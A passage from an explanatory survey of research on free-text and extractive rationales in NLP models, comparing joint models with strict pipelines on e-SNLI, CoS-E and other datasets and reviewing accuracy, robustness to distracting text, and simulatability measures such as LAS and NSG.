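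e-SNLI differs mainly because its annotators had instructions to write self-contained explanations. Their wording often reveals the label too. Explanations of neutral pairs tend to say that one thing "does not imply" another, and explanations of contradictions that something "cannot be" the case. Since the three labels never change, a predictor can learn such phrases once and use them everywhere. CoS-E has no equivalent, because "have fun" may be the right answer to one question and absent from the next. The rationales in version 1.11 are also short, at about 7 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average compared with nearly 13 in version 1.0, and many of them are the noise described earlier.

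Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that even if dataset designers asked for self-contained rationales on every task, answering a question without reading it would be no more natural.

The last column shows the effect of poor rationales. Replacing human rationales with the pipeline's own lowers accuracy by 8.56 points on e-SNLI, 31.37 on CoS-E v1.0 and 23.18 on v1.11. On every dataset this drop is larger than the one from hiding the input, although on v1.11 it is only about twice as large.

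Bad writing accounts for only part of that loss. The annotators knew the correct answer when they wrote their rationales, while the first model has to work it out. Even the T5 model that reads the question and answers directly gets about 31 percent of the v1.0 questions wrong. Many of the pipeline's poor rationales are presumably reasonable defences of a wrong answer.

Giving the second model the input as well as the rationale still leaves accuracy below that of the model without rationales. Wiegreffe and colleagues also scored the IR→O predictor on the first model's rationales. Their scores imply accuracies of 89.32, 57.05 and 48.98 percent, only 0.21, 3.58 and 3.53 points above the strict pipeline. The predictor had trained on human rationales, which nearly always support the right answer, so training did little to teach it to discount them.

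Better rationales make the R→O predictor more accurate. When it read rationales from the joint model, with the joint model's label removed, its accuracy rose to 90.52 percent on e-SNLI, 62.00 on CoS-E v1.0 and 53.15 on v1.11, each within three points of the joint model's own accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that a model needs to train on labels to write good rationales.

They also point out that e-SNLI gives a generator without labels more chance to learn which features go with each answer, because it has over half a million training examples for three labels. CoS-E v1.0 has 6,387 different answer options, nearly as many as it has training examples, so most options appear only a few times. This would explain why training on labels improved the rationales so much more on CoS-E.

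But label leakage could produce the same result. A predictor could easily get the answer from a rationale that merely restates it, as the joint model's rationale did for the hamburger question. The experiment shows that joint rationales identify the answer better, which is enough to explain the accuracy gap but doesn't make them better explanations.

It also suggests that a strict pipeline could be improved by training the first model on labels and rationales together, then passing on only the rationale. The second model would still depend only on the rationale. However, if the first model writes its label first, the real decision comes before the rationale, and the pipeline becomes a case of the hidden "predict-select-predict" process that Jacovi and Goldberg criticized.

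### Why learning to explain can cost accuracy

The T5 joint models generate the label first and pick each token greedily, so the rationale cannot change the label at test time, and any loss of accuracy must come from training.

One likely cause is competition between the two tasks. T5 treats the label and the rationale as one string, and its training error covers every token. A CommonsenseQA answer is often one or two words, and the rationale is usually longer, so most of the error concerns the wording of rationales. Camburu and colleagues had a weight that could correct for this imbalance, and their joint model lost almost no accuracy.

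Ross and colleagues had the same problem with their own joint models. In early trials, the models did better if they saw every training example twice, once with its rationale and once with only the label. They suspected that models trained only on the version with rationales were overfitting to the rationales. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained their joint models on the version with rationales.

Larger joint models may lose less accuracy. Narang and colleagues also trained a joint T5 model with 11 billion parameters, 50 times the size of T5-Base. It reached 92.3 percent on e-SNLI, where the best earlier result was 91.6, and 82.7 percent on CoS-E, where the best was 83.7. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, it scored 86.6 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while a T5 of the same size without explanations scored 87.6. That one-point loss is much smaller than the six points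 T5-Base lost on CoS-E v1.11. However, of the three results for the 11-billion-parameter model, only the one on MultiRC compares the same model with and without explanations.

The number of explanations in the training data seems to have little effect on accuracy. Narang and colleagues removed most of the explanations from their training sets and kept all the labels. Accuracy on e-SNLI and CoS-E stayed roughly constant, even with only 100 explanations left.

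Few comparisons of this kind use newer models. Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, fine-tuned two models with about eight billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to predict from an investigator's report whether a death was an overdose. The joint model wrote standard statements such as "There is injection equipment reported on-scene" along with its prediction. In the strict pipeline, a small medical text model picked out the sentences relevant to a list of features chosen by experts, and the larger model received only those sentences. The scores are macro-F1 on 927 test reports.

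| Model | No rationale | Joint model | Strict pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.811 | 0.779 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.766 | 0.768 | 0.765 |

Here the strict pipeline nearly matched the joint model, and both scored below pipelines whose predictor also read the report. The result shows that strict pipelines don't always lose by a wide margin, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the design. The joint model and the pipeline used different kinds of rationale, and the small model that selected sentences had learned from the combined judgments of three much larger ones. The task also suits a pipeline, because the evidence is in the report and the model only has to find it. The long-document tasks on which FRESH nearly matched a full-text model are similar in this way.

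Asking a model to explain its predictions, without special training, sometimes improves its accuracy. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 to support their predictions with evidence from a document. On reports of medical trials, accuracy rose by 7.9 points for GPT-4 and 6.4 for Gemini. On health claims, it rose by 5.0 and 3.2 points. The effect on three other datasets was marginal and sometimes negative. When the order of label and evidence mattered for GPT-4, putting the label first was usually better.

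### Misleading clues in the training data

A model can be accurate on an ordinary test set while relying on shortcuts. In the data behind e-SNLI, the word "sleeping" is correlated with contradiction and "outdoors" with entailment. These correlations are spurious because the words are not reasons for the labels. Human rationales might teach a model to use better reasons.

The earliest evidence that training with explanations improves accuracy on other datasets is weak. Camburu and colleagues tested their joint model on two other inference datasets without further training. It scored 53.54 percent on SICK-E, compared with 53.27 for the model without explanations, and 57.16 on MultiNLI, compared with 57.00. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

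They had slightly more success when they reused the encoder's sentence vectors for ten other tasks. The joint model's vectors were significantly better than InferSent's on four tasks and worse on one. As a control, they trained a network to reproduce the two sentences instead of explaining the label, and its vectors were significantly worse than InferSent's on six tasks and better on two. Training on explanations therefore improved the vectors in a way that the extra writing task alone did not.

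Ross and colleagues studied the question on a larger scale, with more than 700 models. They used two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters. The training sets had 1,000 to 100,000 examples for natural language inference and 1,000 to 7,598 for commonsense questions. They compared each joint model with a version that learned only the labels, and averaged the results over five random seeds for inference and ten for commonsense questions.

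For natural language inference, they used two outside challenge sets. HANS consists of sentence pairs made from templates to expose reliance on superficial patterns of syntax. CAD contains examples that people edited so that the correct label changed. They also picked out hard examples from the original test set. They listed every word with a statistically significant link to a label in the training data, and kept the test examples in which such words pointed to the wrong label. They also treated a large overlap in words between the two sentences as a clue, since it usually accompanies entailment. A further subset contained examples that a classifier got wrong when it saw only the hypothesis.

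With little training data, rationales made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust on inference. With more data, rationales made every model except BART-Large worse on at least some measures. The T5 models gave mixed results and did worse on HANS at every training size. On commonsense questions the effects were smaller and less regular, and most of the gains on the hard subset were about as large as the statistical error. That may be because the commonsense data had fewer misleading clues to correct. The team found only 43, compared with 3,496 in the inference data.

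Within each model family, the larger model usually gained more accuracy from rationales, or lost less. With more data, rationales lowered the accuracy of BART-Base but not BART-Large. The pattern did not hold across families, so a larger T5 did not reliably benefit more than a smaller BART.

Rationales might help only by giving the model a second task, which could keep it from overfitting to the labels. Ross and colleagues tested this by shuffling the rationales, so that each training example was paired with another example's rationale. The table shows the results for BART-Large with 1,000 examples, and the last two columns give the change in percentage points.

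| Test set | No rationales (%) | Correct rationales | Shuffled rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 84.62 | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| CAD | 71.20 | +1.75 | −2.11 |
| HANS | 50.18 | +0.44 | +0.86 |
| Hypothesis-only classifier fails | 73.68 | +1.56 | −1.81 |
| Clues point to the wrong label | 73.82 | +2.04 | −2.51 |

Shuffled rationales lowered scores on four of the five tests, so the content of the rationales matters. HANS is the exception, but a small gain near 50 percent on HANS is poor evidence that a model has learned better reasons. Always giving the same answer scores 50 percent, so a model at 50.18 has learned almost nothing that helps on this test. For T5-Large, shuffled rationales raised the HANS score by 3.02 points, while correct ones lowered it by 1.13.

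The kind of rationale also affects accuracy. The ECQA dataset has separate explanations of why the right answer is right and why the others are wrong. For a question about where to get a dog, the first kind says that pet stores sell animals, and the second says that dogs found outside are strays and that the neighbour's dog belongs to the neighbour. With 1,000 examples, explanations of the right answer raised BART-Large's accuracy by 2.2 points, explanations of the wrong answers lowered it by 4.1, and a combination of the two lowered it by 2.3. Cutting the longer explanations to the same maximum length did not remove the losses. GPT-2 Medium, however, gained from all three kinds, including 2.6 points from the combination.

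These results fit the earlier accuracy figures fairly well. When labels are scarce, a rationale carries information that the model could not easily get from the labels alone. That information adds less as labels become plentiful, but the model must still learn to write rationales. Ross and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They also trained no pipelines, so their study shows when rationales help a joint model but not how joint models compare with pipelines.

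### Distracting text

A strict pipeline may have an advantage that no joint model shares, because a misleading sentence cannot affect the second stage if the first stage leaves it out. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this with extractive rationales. They trained the two stages together, unlike in FRESH, but the predictor still received only the selected text.

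At test time, the researchers added a sentence that looked relevant but did not change the correct answer. For example, a favourable beer review might contain the added sentence "The tea looks horrible." For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the passage. They compared a model that read everything with two ways of selecting rationales: VIB, which samples the selection during training, and SPECTRA, which computes it without randomness. Each table cell gives the score before and after the addition, averaged over placing the sentence at the start and at the end.

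| Dataset | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD (question answering) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues judge robustness by the size of the drop, by which the extractive models do better on four of the five datasets. Someone who expects distracting text would care more about the scores after it is added, and these favour the extractive models less. On SQuAD, the full-text model drops the most but still scores highest because it started much higher. On MultiRC, all three models score within a point of each other. The extractive models have a clear lead only on the beer reviews and,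 for VIB, on FEVER.

In the hotel reviews, the selector often chose the distracting text. The task is to judge cleanliness, and the added sentences included "My car is dirty." VIB put the adjective in its rationale 98.5 percent of the time when it was "dirty" or "clean", compared with 50 percent for "old" or "new". The predictor then has little other text to outweigh the misleading adjective, while the full-text model still has the rest of the review.

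VIB's score on SQuAD also depended on where the extra sentence was placed. It fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence came last, and to 40.9 when it came first. The selector had apparently learned where useful sentences tend to be, as well as what they contain.

Training the selector on human rationales did not make it more robust. Chen and colleagues report larger accuracy drops for VIB with this extra training, for example 8.8 points instead of 5.2 on FEVER. The drops were larger mostly because the extra training raised accuracy on clean text. On the altered text, the two versions were at most 1.2 points apart on all three datasets with human rationales.

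The team got better results with a simpler remedy, which was to insert two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalize the selector for choosing them. This raised VIB's accuracy on altered FEVER passages from 82.6 to 87.0 percent, almost its level on unaltered ones. The selector learned to ignore sentences written specifically to mislead it, even though the sentences added in training were unrelated to the passages.

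An extractive model's rationale can change even when its prediction does not. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) searched for additions to the input that would cause this, and found existing models highly vulnerable. Training that made the predictions more robust did not significantly protect the rationales, so a user could see a correct prediction with irrelevant words highlighted as the rationale.

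### Nineteen unfamiliar datasets

The widest test of joint models on unfamiliar data is *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*. It trained about 700 versions of T5-Large and OLMo-7B on either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations written by GPT-3. Some versions used the full dataset, and others used between 1 and 128 examples per label. It then tested them all on 19 datasets not used in training, which covered inference, fact-checking and detecting invented content in summaries.

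The table gives average macro-F1, as a percentage, for four of the models.

| Model and training data | Inference | Fact-checking | Summaries | All 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, all of e-SNLI | 58.4 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.3 |
| T5-Large, all of e-FEVER | 55.7 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 56.9 |
| OLMo-7B, 128 examples per label from e-SNLI | 55.0 | 55.2 | 58.3 | 55.7 |
| OLMo-7B, 128 examples per label from e-FEVER | 61.0 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 63.2 |

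The source of the training data mattered more than the method of choosing examples from it. OLMo-7B did much better on unfamiliar datasets after training on e-FEVER than after training on e-SNLI, even though e-FEVER's explanations are synthetic and often poor. The e-SNLI version's macro-F1 fell from 86 on e-SNLI itself to 54 on the nine unfamiliar datasets with three labels, while the e-FEVER version's fell only from 69 to 59. High accuracy on e-SNLI, the dataset used in most comparisons of joint models and pipelines, is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on other datasets.

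T5-Large needed very few examples. On e-FEVER, its scores levelled off after two per label, probably because T5 had already been trained on other inference datasets. OLMo-7B, which had not, started low and kept improving.

The best of the four models was more accurate than always choosing the most common label on 15 datasets, equally accurate on two and less accurate on two. On all 14 datasets where the best published result is also an accuracy figure, the model scored lower, often by a wide margin. On SICK, for example, it reached 64.2 percent, while the best published result was 90.3 percent. These results do not show whether the rationales helped or hurt accuracy, because the evaluation included neither a pipeline nor a version fine-tuned only on labels.

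In the evaluation, models with more accurate labels tended to write explanations that scored higher on an automatic measure called Acceptability. This is weaker evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and explanation quality than it appears, because every explanation was scored against the correct label. A good explanation of a wrong label would still score badly, so some of the correlation follows from the way the measure works.

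## Simulation tests: whether a rationale helps a reader predict the answer

Accuracy doesn't measure whether a model's rationales are useful, so researchers also give the rationales to a reader, usually another trained model, and check whether the reader gets better at predicting an answer. Joint models beat strict pipelines on these tests, as they do on accuracy. But Hase and colleagues, who varied two of the design choices separately, got their best results from a two-stage model.

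### The trouble with word overlap

Early papers on free-text rationales mostly scored them with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the words and short phrases a rationale shares with a human-written one. For the hamburger question, the human wrote "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." "People enjoy eating together" would be a good rationale, but it shares no words with the human one. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates indigestion" supports a wrong answer, yet six of its seven words match.

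Hase and colleagues also point out that human rationales support the correct label, so a model that gives the wrong label gets a higher BLEU score for explaining the correct label than for explaining the one it predicted. Wiegreffe and colleagues chose not to report BLEU, partly because it correlates poorly with human judgments.

A simulation test requires a reader but no reference text. The reader can be a person or a trained model. People are slow, and Wiegreffe and colleagues had more than 250,000 cases to score. A trained model can read them all and apply the same standard to each.

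### A reader that sees only the rationale

The second model in Wiegreffe and colleagues' strict pipeline acts as such a reader, since it learned to predict labels from human rationales alone. It was more accurate with the joint model's rationales than with the pipeline's own. The table gives its accuracy in percent, and the last column shows how much of the accuracy gap between pipeline and human rationales the joint model's rationales close.

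| Dataset | Human rationales | Joint model's rationales | Pipeline's rationales | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67 | 90.52 | 89.11 | 16% |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 84.84 | 62.00 | 53.47 | 27% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 68.63 | 53.15 | 45.45 | 33% |

On every dataset, the joint model's rationales remain much closer to the pipeline's than to human ones.

Some of the advantage of the joint model's rationales over the pipeline's probably comes from label leakage, where the rationale gives away the answer. When asked where a man would install air conditioning to watch a game, the joint model answered "house" and explained that "a house is the only place that would have air conditioning." When asked about communicating with a boss, it chose "transfer of information" and wrote that this was "the only option that would be appropriate".

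### A quality score that also measures accuracy

In their other test, Wiegreffe and colleagues let the reader see the input as well. They define the quality of a set of rationales as

accuracy(IR→O) − accuracy(I→O)

The automatic simulation score is the accuracy of a reader given the input and the rationale, minus the accuracy of a model given only the input. One of the researchers graded 60 examples from e-SNLI and 60 from CoS-E v1.11 by hand and agreed with the automatic score on 82.5 percent of them.

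| Dataset | Human rationales | Joint model's rationales | Pipeline's rationales | Joint model's label accuracy minus accuracy(I→O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | +7.77 | −0.86 | −1.63 | −0.14 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | +21.26 | −6.21 | −12.11 | −4.32 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | +19.09 | −6.06 | −12.77 | −6.14 |

Both kinds of generated rationale have negative scores, so a reader would have done better to ignore them. The joint model's are less harmful.

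However, the reader has to predict the correct label, which may not be the label that the rationale supports. A sensible rationale for a wrong answer will push the reader towards that answer and lower the score. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can therefore mean either poor rationales or poor label predictions. They used correct labels because other experiments in the same paper corrupt the input so heavily that the model's own labels can't be used as a target.

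If the joint model's rationales conveyed its chosen label perfectly and the reader always adopted that label, the reader would be exactly as accurate as the model, and the quality score would equal the figure in the last column of the table. On CoS-E v1.11 the actual score is almost the same as this figure, and on v1.0 it is about two points lower. Wrong labels alone could therefore account for most of the joint model's negative score on the commonsense questions.

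The same problem affects the comparison with the pipeline. The joint model's labels are more accurate than the pipeline's by 11.37 points on v1.0 and 10.16 points on v1.11, while its quality scores are only 5.90 and 6.71 points higher. The test gives little reason to think that the joint model explains its answers better, since its higher quality scores may come from its more accurate labels.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

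Hase and colleagues avoid this problem by having the reader predict the label that the model gave, right or wrong. Even then, a correct prediction may not reflect the quality of the rationale, because the reader might have guessed the label from the input alone, or the rationale might have revealed the label.

To deal with easy guesses, they subtract the reader's accuracy without the rationale from its accuracy with it. To deal with leakage, they divide the cases into two groups. A rationale counts as leaking if the reader can predict the model's label from the rationale alone. They compute the gain in each group and take the plain average:

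G₁ = accuracy(I, R) − accuracy(I), over cases with leaking rationales

G₀ = accuracy(I, R) − accuracy(I), over cases with non-leaking rationales

LAS = ½ · (G₁ + G₀)

A single T5-Base reader predicts the answer from the input, from the rationale and from both. The researchers hid either the input or the rationale in a random share of the training examples. Without this step, the reader relied too much on rationales and did badly when given only the input, which would have made the rationales look more useful than they were.

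For each example, a rationale scores +1 if it helps the reader predict the answer, 0 if it makes no difference and −1 if it makes the prediction worse. One CoS-E question asks when people buy more products, and the choices are "economic boom", "disagreements" and "being able to use". The human label is "economic boom", but the human rationale reads only "being able to use", one of the wrong choices. The rationale scores −1 because the reader predicted the label correctly from the question alone but incorrectly after seeing the rationale.

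The adjustment can reverse the verdict on a model. Imagine 100 cases in which 80 rationales leak and 20 do not.

| Rationales | Cases | Reader right with rationale | Reader right without | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 78 | 72 | +7.5 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 14 | −10 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 86 | +4 |

The plain gain is 4 points, so the rationales seem useful by that measure. But LAS is ½ · (7.5 − 10) = −1.25, because the gain is 7.5 points when the rationale gives the answer away and −10 when it does not. The rationales in the second group tend to mislead the reader.

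Each non-leaking case here counts four times as much as a leaking one. Hase and colleagues weighted the two groups equally so that leaking rationales wouldn't dominate the score. They estimate that about 85 percent of human rationales in CoS-E leak, and about 97 percent in e-SNLI. They don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good reason for an answer often implies the answer. But with equal weighting, half the e-SNLI score can depend on 3 percent of the cases, so the confidence intervals are sometimes wide.

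LAS reduces the reward for leaking but does not remove it. A rationale that only restates the answer falls into the leaking group, where it still raises the score whenever the reader could not have guessed the answer from the input alone.

### Four models in a two-by-two design

Hase and colleagues used LAS to compare the four models introduced earlier, all based on T5-Base. They trained the models on CoS-E v1.0 and, to save computing time, on a tenth of e-SNLI.

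Two of the designs use a single network for both tasks, with a word at the start of the input telling it whether to predict or explain. In one version, the network does each task from the input alone, so its label doesn't depend on the rationale as it can in chain-of-thought reasoning. In the other, the network receives its own predicted label and explains it.

The two-stage models are input-visible pipelines, and the answer-conditioned one writes a rationale for every possible answer.

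The table gives LAS with 95 percent confidence intervals, and the reader's accuracy when it has both the input and the rationale.

| Source of rationales | e-SNLI: LAS | e-SNLI: reader's accuracy (%) | CoS-E: LAS | CoS-E: reader's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36 | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 90.11 |
| One model, from input only | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72 | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 81.05 |
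| One model, answer-conditioned | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97 | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 92.31 |
| Two-stage, from input only | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 82.21 |
| Two-stage, answer-conditioned | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84 | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 88.53 |

Conditioning the rationale on an answer raised LAS by 20.2 points on e-SNLI and 5.8 on CoS-E in the single model, and by 6.2 and 6.6 points, respectively, in the two-stage model. The confidence intervals overlap only for the single model on CoS-E.

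The two-stage model that explains every answer has the highest LAS of the four models on both datasets, and its scores are close to those of human rationales. The two-stage version always scores higher than the single model when both use the same conditioning, but on e-SNLI the scores of the two answer-conditioned models are too close to tell apart.

Hase and colleagues retrained all the models with two more random seeds. Both patterns held in every comparison, but the size of the effects varied more. The score of −15.83 was unusually low. The same design scored −5.55 and −4.66 with the other seeds, so the benefit of conditioning in the single model on e-SNLI was closer to 7 points than 20 in those runs.

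The single model that explains from the input alone does badly because its non-leaking rationales mislead the reader. A likely reason is that only shared weights connect its rationale to its label, so it can predict one answer and give a rationale for another. BLEU barely reflects this problem. On e-SNLI, the four models' BLEU scores are between 19.4 and 20.9, but their LAS scores differ by up to 22.6 points.

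None of the four designs was significantly more or less accurate than a T5 that only predicts labels. The largest differences were losses of 0.47 points on e-SNLI and 2.10 points on CoS-E, both for two-stage models. With only 950 CoS-E validation questions, a significance test could easily miss a real loss of two points. Still, both single models were slightly more accurate than the baseline on CoS-E v1.0, where the joint model of Wiegreffe and colleagues lost 4.32 points. That model learned the label and the rationale as one string, while Hase and colleagues trained the two tasks separately within one network and gave them equal weight.

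They also tried to train the single models for simulatability directly, by rewarding rationales that helped a reader and penalizing those that leaked. One version of this training cut leakage from 85.6 to 75.2 percent and raised LAS from −1.31 to 3.08 for the answer-conditioned model on CoS-E, but only one of its four changes in LAS was statistically significant. Another version, which used reinforcement learning, was unstable.

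### Comparisons that change several things at once

The usual comparison between an answer-first joint model and a strict pipeline changes all three design choices at once, so readers can't tell from the result alone which choice caused it.

The closest equivalent in the two-by-two design compares the single answer-conditioned model with the two-stage model that explains from the input alone. The single model is 3.8 points ahead on e-SNLI and 5.1 points behind on CoS-E, but with another seed it is 3.9 points ahead on CoS-E. The full design shows that conditioning on the answer helped the single model, while having two stages helped the other. Because these effects worked against each other, a researcher who ran only this comparison might have concluded that the number of networks has no consistent effect.

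Training on labels may not help a model write rationales much unless the model also receives the particular answer it has to explain. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded from the rationale-only test that a model must train on labels to write good rationales. But in the experiment by Hase and colleagues, the only model that explained from the input alone had trained on labels too, and it scored lowest. The two studies use different measures, so this is only a plausible reading. The two-by-two design doesn't show the effect of hiding the input, because Hase and colleagues always let the predictor see it. Wiegreffe and colleagues did isolate that effect, in the test described earlier that gave predictors human rationales with and without the input.

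Architecture alone doesn't explain the advantage of two stages either. The two-stage models have twice as many parameters, and one of their networks only writes rationales. Their predictor takes the rationale as input, so its label can shift towards whatever the rationale supports. That would make the label easier to simulate, even if the rationale was wrong.

Conditioning a rationale on the label can raise its LAS score without making it faithful. A model that receives a label can easily write a rationale that points to it. But in the single model the label is already fixed, so the rationale cannot have contributed to it. In the two-stage model, rationales can affect the choice of label because the model compares rationales for all the answers before it chooses.

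### How well T5 stands in for a person

Three of the researchers checked the T5 reader by making the same predictions themselves on 600 cases. Each case needed three predictions, so the check took 1,800 responses but covered less than 1 percent of the data.

The researchers agreed with T5 about whether a rationale leaked the label in 78 percent of cases, with a rank correlation of 0.53. In most of the disagreements, the researchers could infer the label from the rationale and T5 could not. Agreement about whether a rationale helped, hurt or made no difference was weaker, with a correlation of 0.29. Only 31 percent of the rationales that helped T5 also helped the researchers, and most of the others made no difference to them.

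Sometimes a rationale confused only T5. For example, one sentence pair consists of "Taking a break to watch some TV" and "Taking a neverending break", and the human rationale says that "some TV is not enough to be on a neverending break." T5 got the label wrong after reading this, while the rationale made no difference to the human reader. In general, people were better at predicting human labels, and T5 was better at predicting the labels of other models. Crowdworkers' ratings of the rationales did not correlate well with LAS.

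The choice of reader can also change the scores. When Hase and colleagues used RoBERTa-Large, another pretrained text encoder, as the reader on e-SNLI, the LAS of human rationales fell from 4.31 to −1.09. The answer-conditioned two-stage model still scored highest, at 4.74, but with an interval of ± 9.68. For the two-stage models, the model being explained was also changed to RoBERTa. The ranking on CoS-E is therefore more reliable than the small differences on e-SNLI.

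### Predicting answers to changed questions

In all the tests so far, the reader predicts the model's answer to the same input that the rationale explains. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this forward simulation and distinguishes it from counterfactual simulation, where the reader sees the original input, answer and explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a changed input. Leakage matters much less in counterfactual simulation, because the reader already knows the original answer and a rationale that only repeats it adds nothing.

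Mayne and colleagues based a measure called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) on this idea. The reader sees a question, the model's answer and a similar question, and predicts the model's answer to the similar question. The reader does this once without the model's explanation and once with it.

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the readers' average accuracy from 72.50 to 82.05 percent, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so NSG is 34.7 percent. An NSG of 100 percent would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative NSG means they lowered accuracy.

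The test covered 18 models that were current in early 2026, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets, with each pair made up of an original question and a changed one. In six of the datasets, each question describes a person from a table of records and asks for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The changed question describes another person from the same table who differs in at most two features. Using real records avoids impossible combinations, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas for self-driving cars.

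Explanations helped readers predict the behaviour of all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11.0 percent for the smallest Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters) to 36.5 percent for the four-billion-parameter Gemma. Larger Qwen models had higher scores, but size made no consistent difference among the proprietary models. GPT-5.2 reached 34.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached 28.4 percent.

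NSG varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8 percent on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0 percent on the driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored −30.4 percent, so readers would have predicted its choices better without its explanations. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers are wrong after reading it. This happened in 6 to 15 percent of cases across the models for which they report a rate, but these can include cases that the readers would have got wrong anyway.

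The score still depends on which model reads the explanations. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the five readers, improved from 79.4 to 84.2 percent, while Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0 to 76.9. These gains give NSGs of about 23 and 34 percent for much the same explanations. Without explanations, the readers also predicted changes too often. When the model had kept its answer, they predicted a different one 17 to 39 percent of the time, and explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20 percent. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting this tendency, which an explanation could do without revealing much about the model's criteria.

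These results update the method, but they don't settle the choice between joint models and pipelines because the study included no pipeline. All 18 models wrote their own labels and explanations, some with the answer first and some with it last.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

Any sensible explanation might help a reader predict a model's answers, even if a different model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. No reader came from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation. The table averages over the three best models in each family.

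| Family | NSG with own explanations (%) | NSG with another family's explanations (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped readers predict its answers better than another model's explanations did, and all the differences were statistically significant. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 emphasized that she had only just joined, while Sonnet emphasized her low pay and entry-level post given her age and education. When the question was changed to give her more education and more time at the company, GPT-5.2 switched to predicting that she would stay, and Sonnet did not. All five readers predicted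 each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The table supports a small effect, but explanations from an unrelated model provide roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Another capable model that saw only the question and the answer could therefore supply most of the information that helped readers.

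Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for privileged knowledge in another way and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each model learned to predict itself and, separately, the other model, using the same data about the target. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. This experiment tested yes-or-no predictions rather than written explanations, so both results could be right.

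### What a correct prediction proves

Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If so, a wrong prediction can show that the explanation is incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman earned more than $50,000 in 1994, citing mainly her executive job. Its explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. When the question described a Black, divorced woman with the same job, age, hours and education, Sonnet predicted that she did not earn more than $50,000, so its explanation had left out something that affected the answer.

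One such reversal could be random, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness by sampling repeated answers from two models. They measured an NSG of 35.6 percent for Qwen3-32B. A reader that always knew the model's most likely answer would reach 77.8 percent, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100 percent.

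A successful prediction is weaker evidence of faithfulness. An explanation can predict behaviour well without describing the process behind it, as the borrowed explanations show. Two networks that gave the same answer as each other on every question could also earn the same score for the same explanation, even if they computed their answers in completely different ways. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not about a model's internal computation.

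An explanation may be faithful even if it doesn't improve the reader's predictions. The reader may have been able to predict the answer already, or may have been too weak to apply a correct explanation to the new case.

### Open-ended prompts and human readers

Explanations were much less helpful in the study by Karvonen and colleagues, which used open-ended prompts instead of tables of records. Their system searches a model's responses for surprising behaviour, then edits the prompt and samples new responses to find the cause. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

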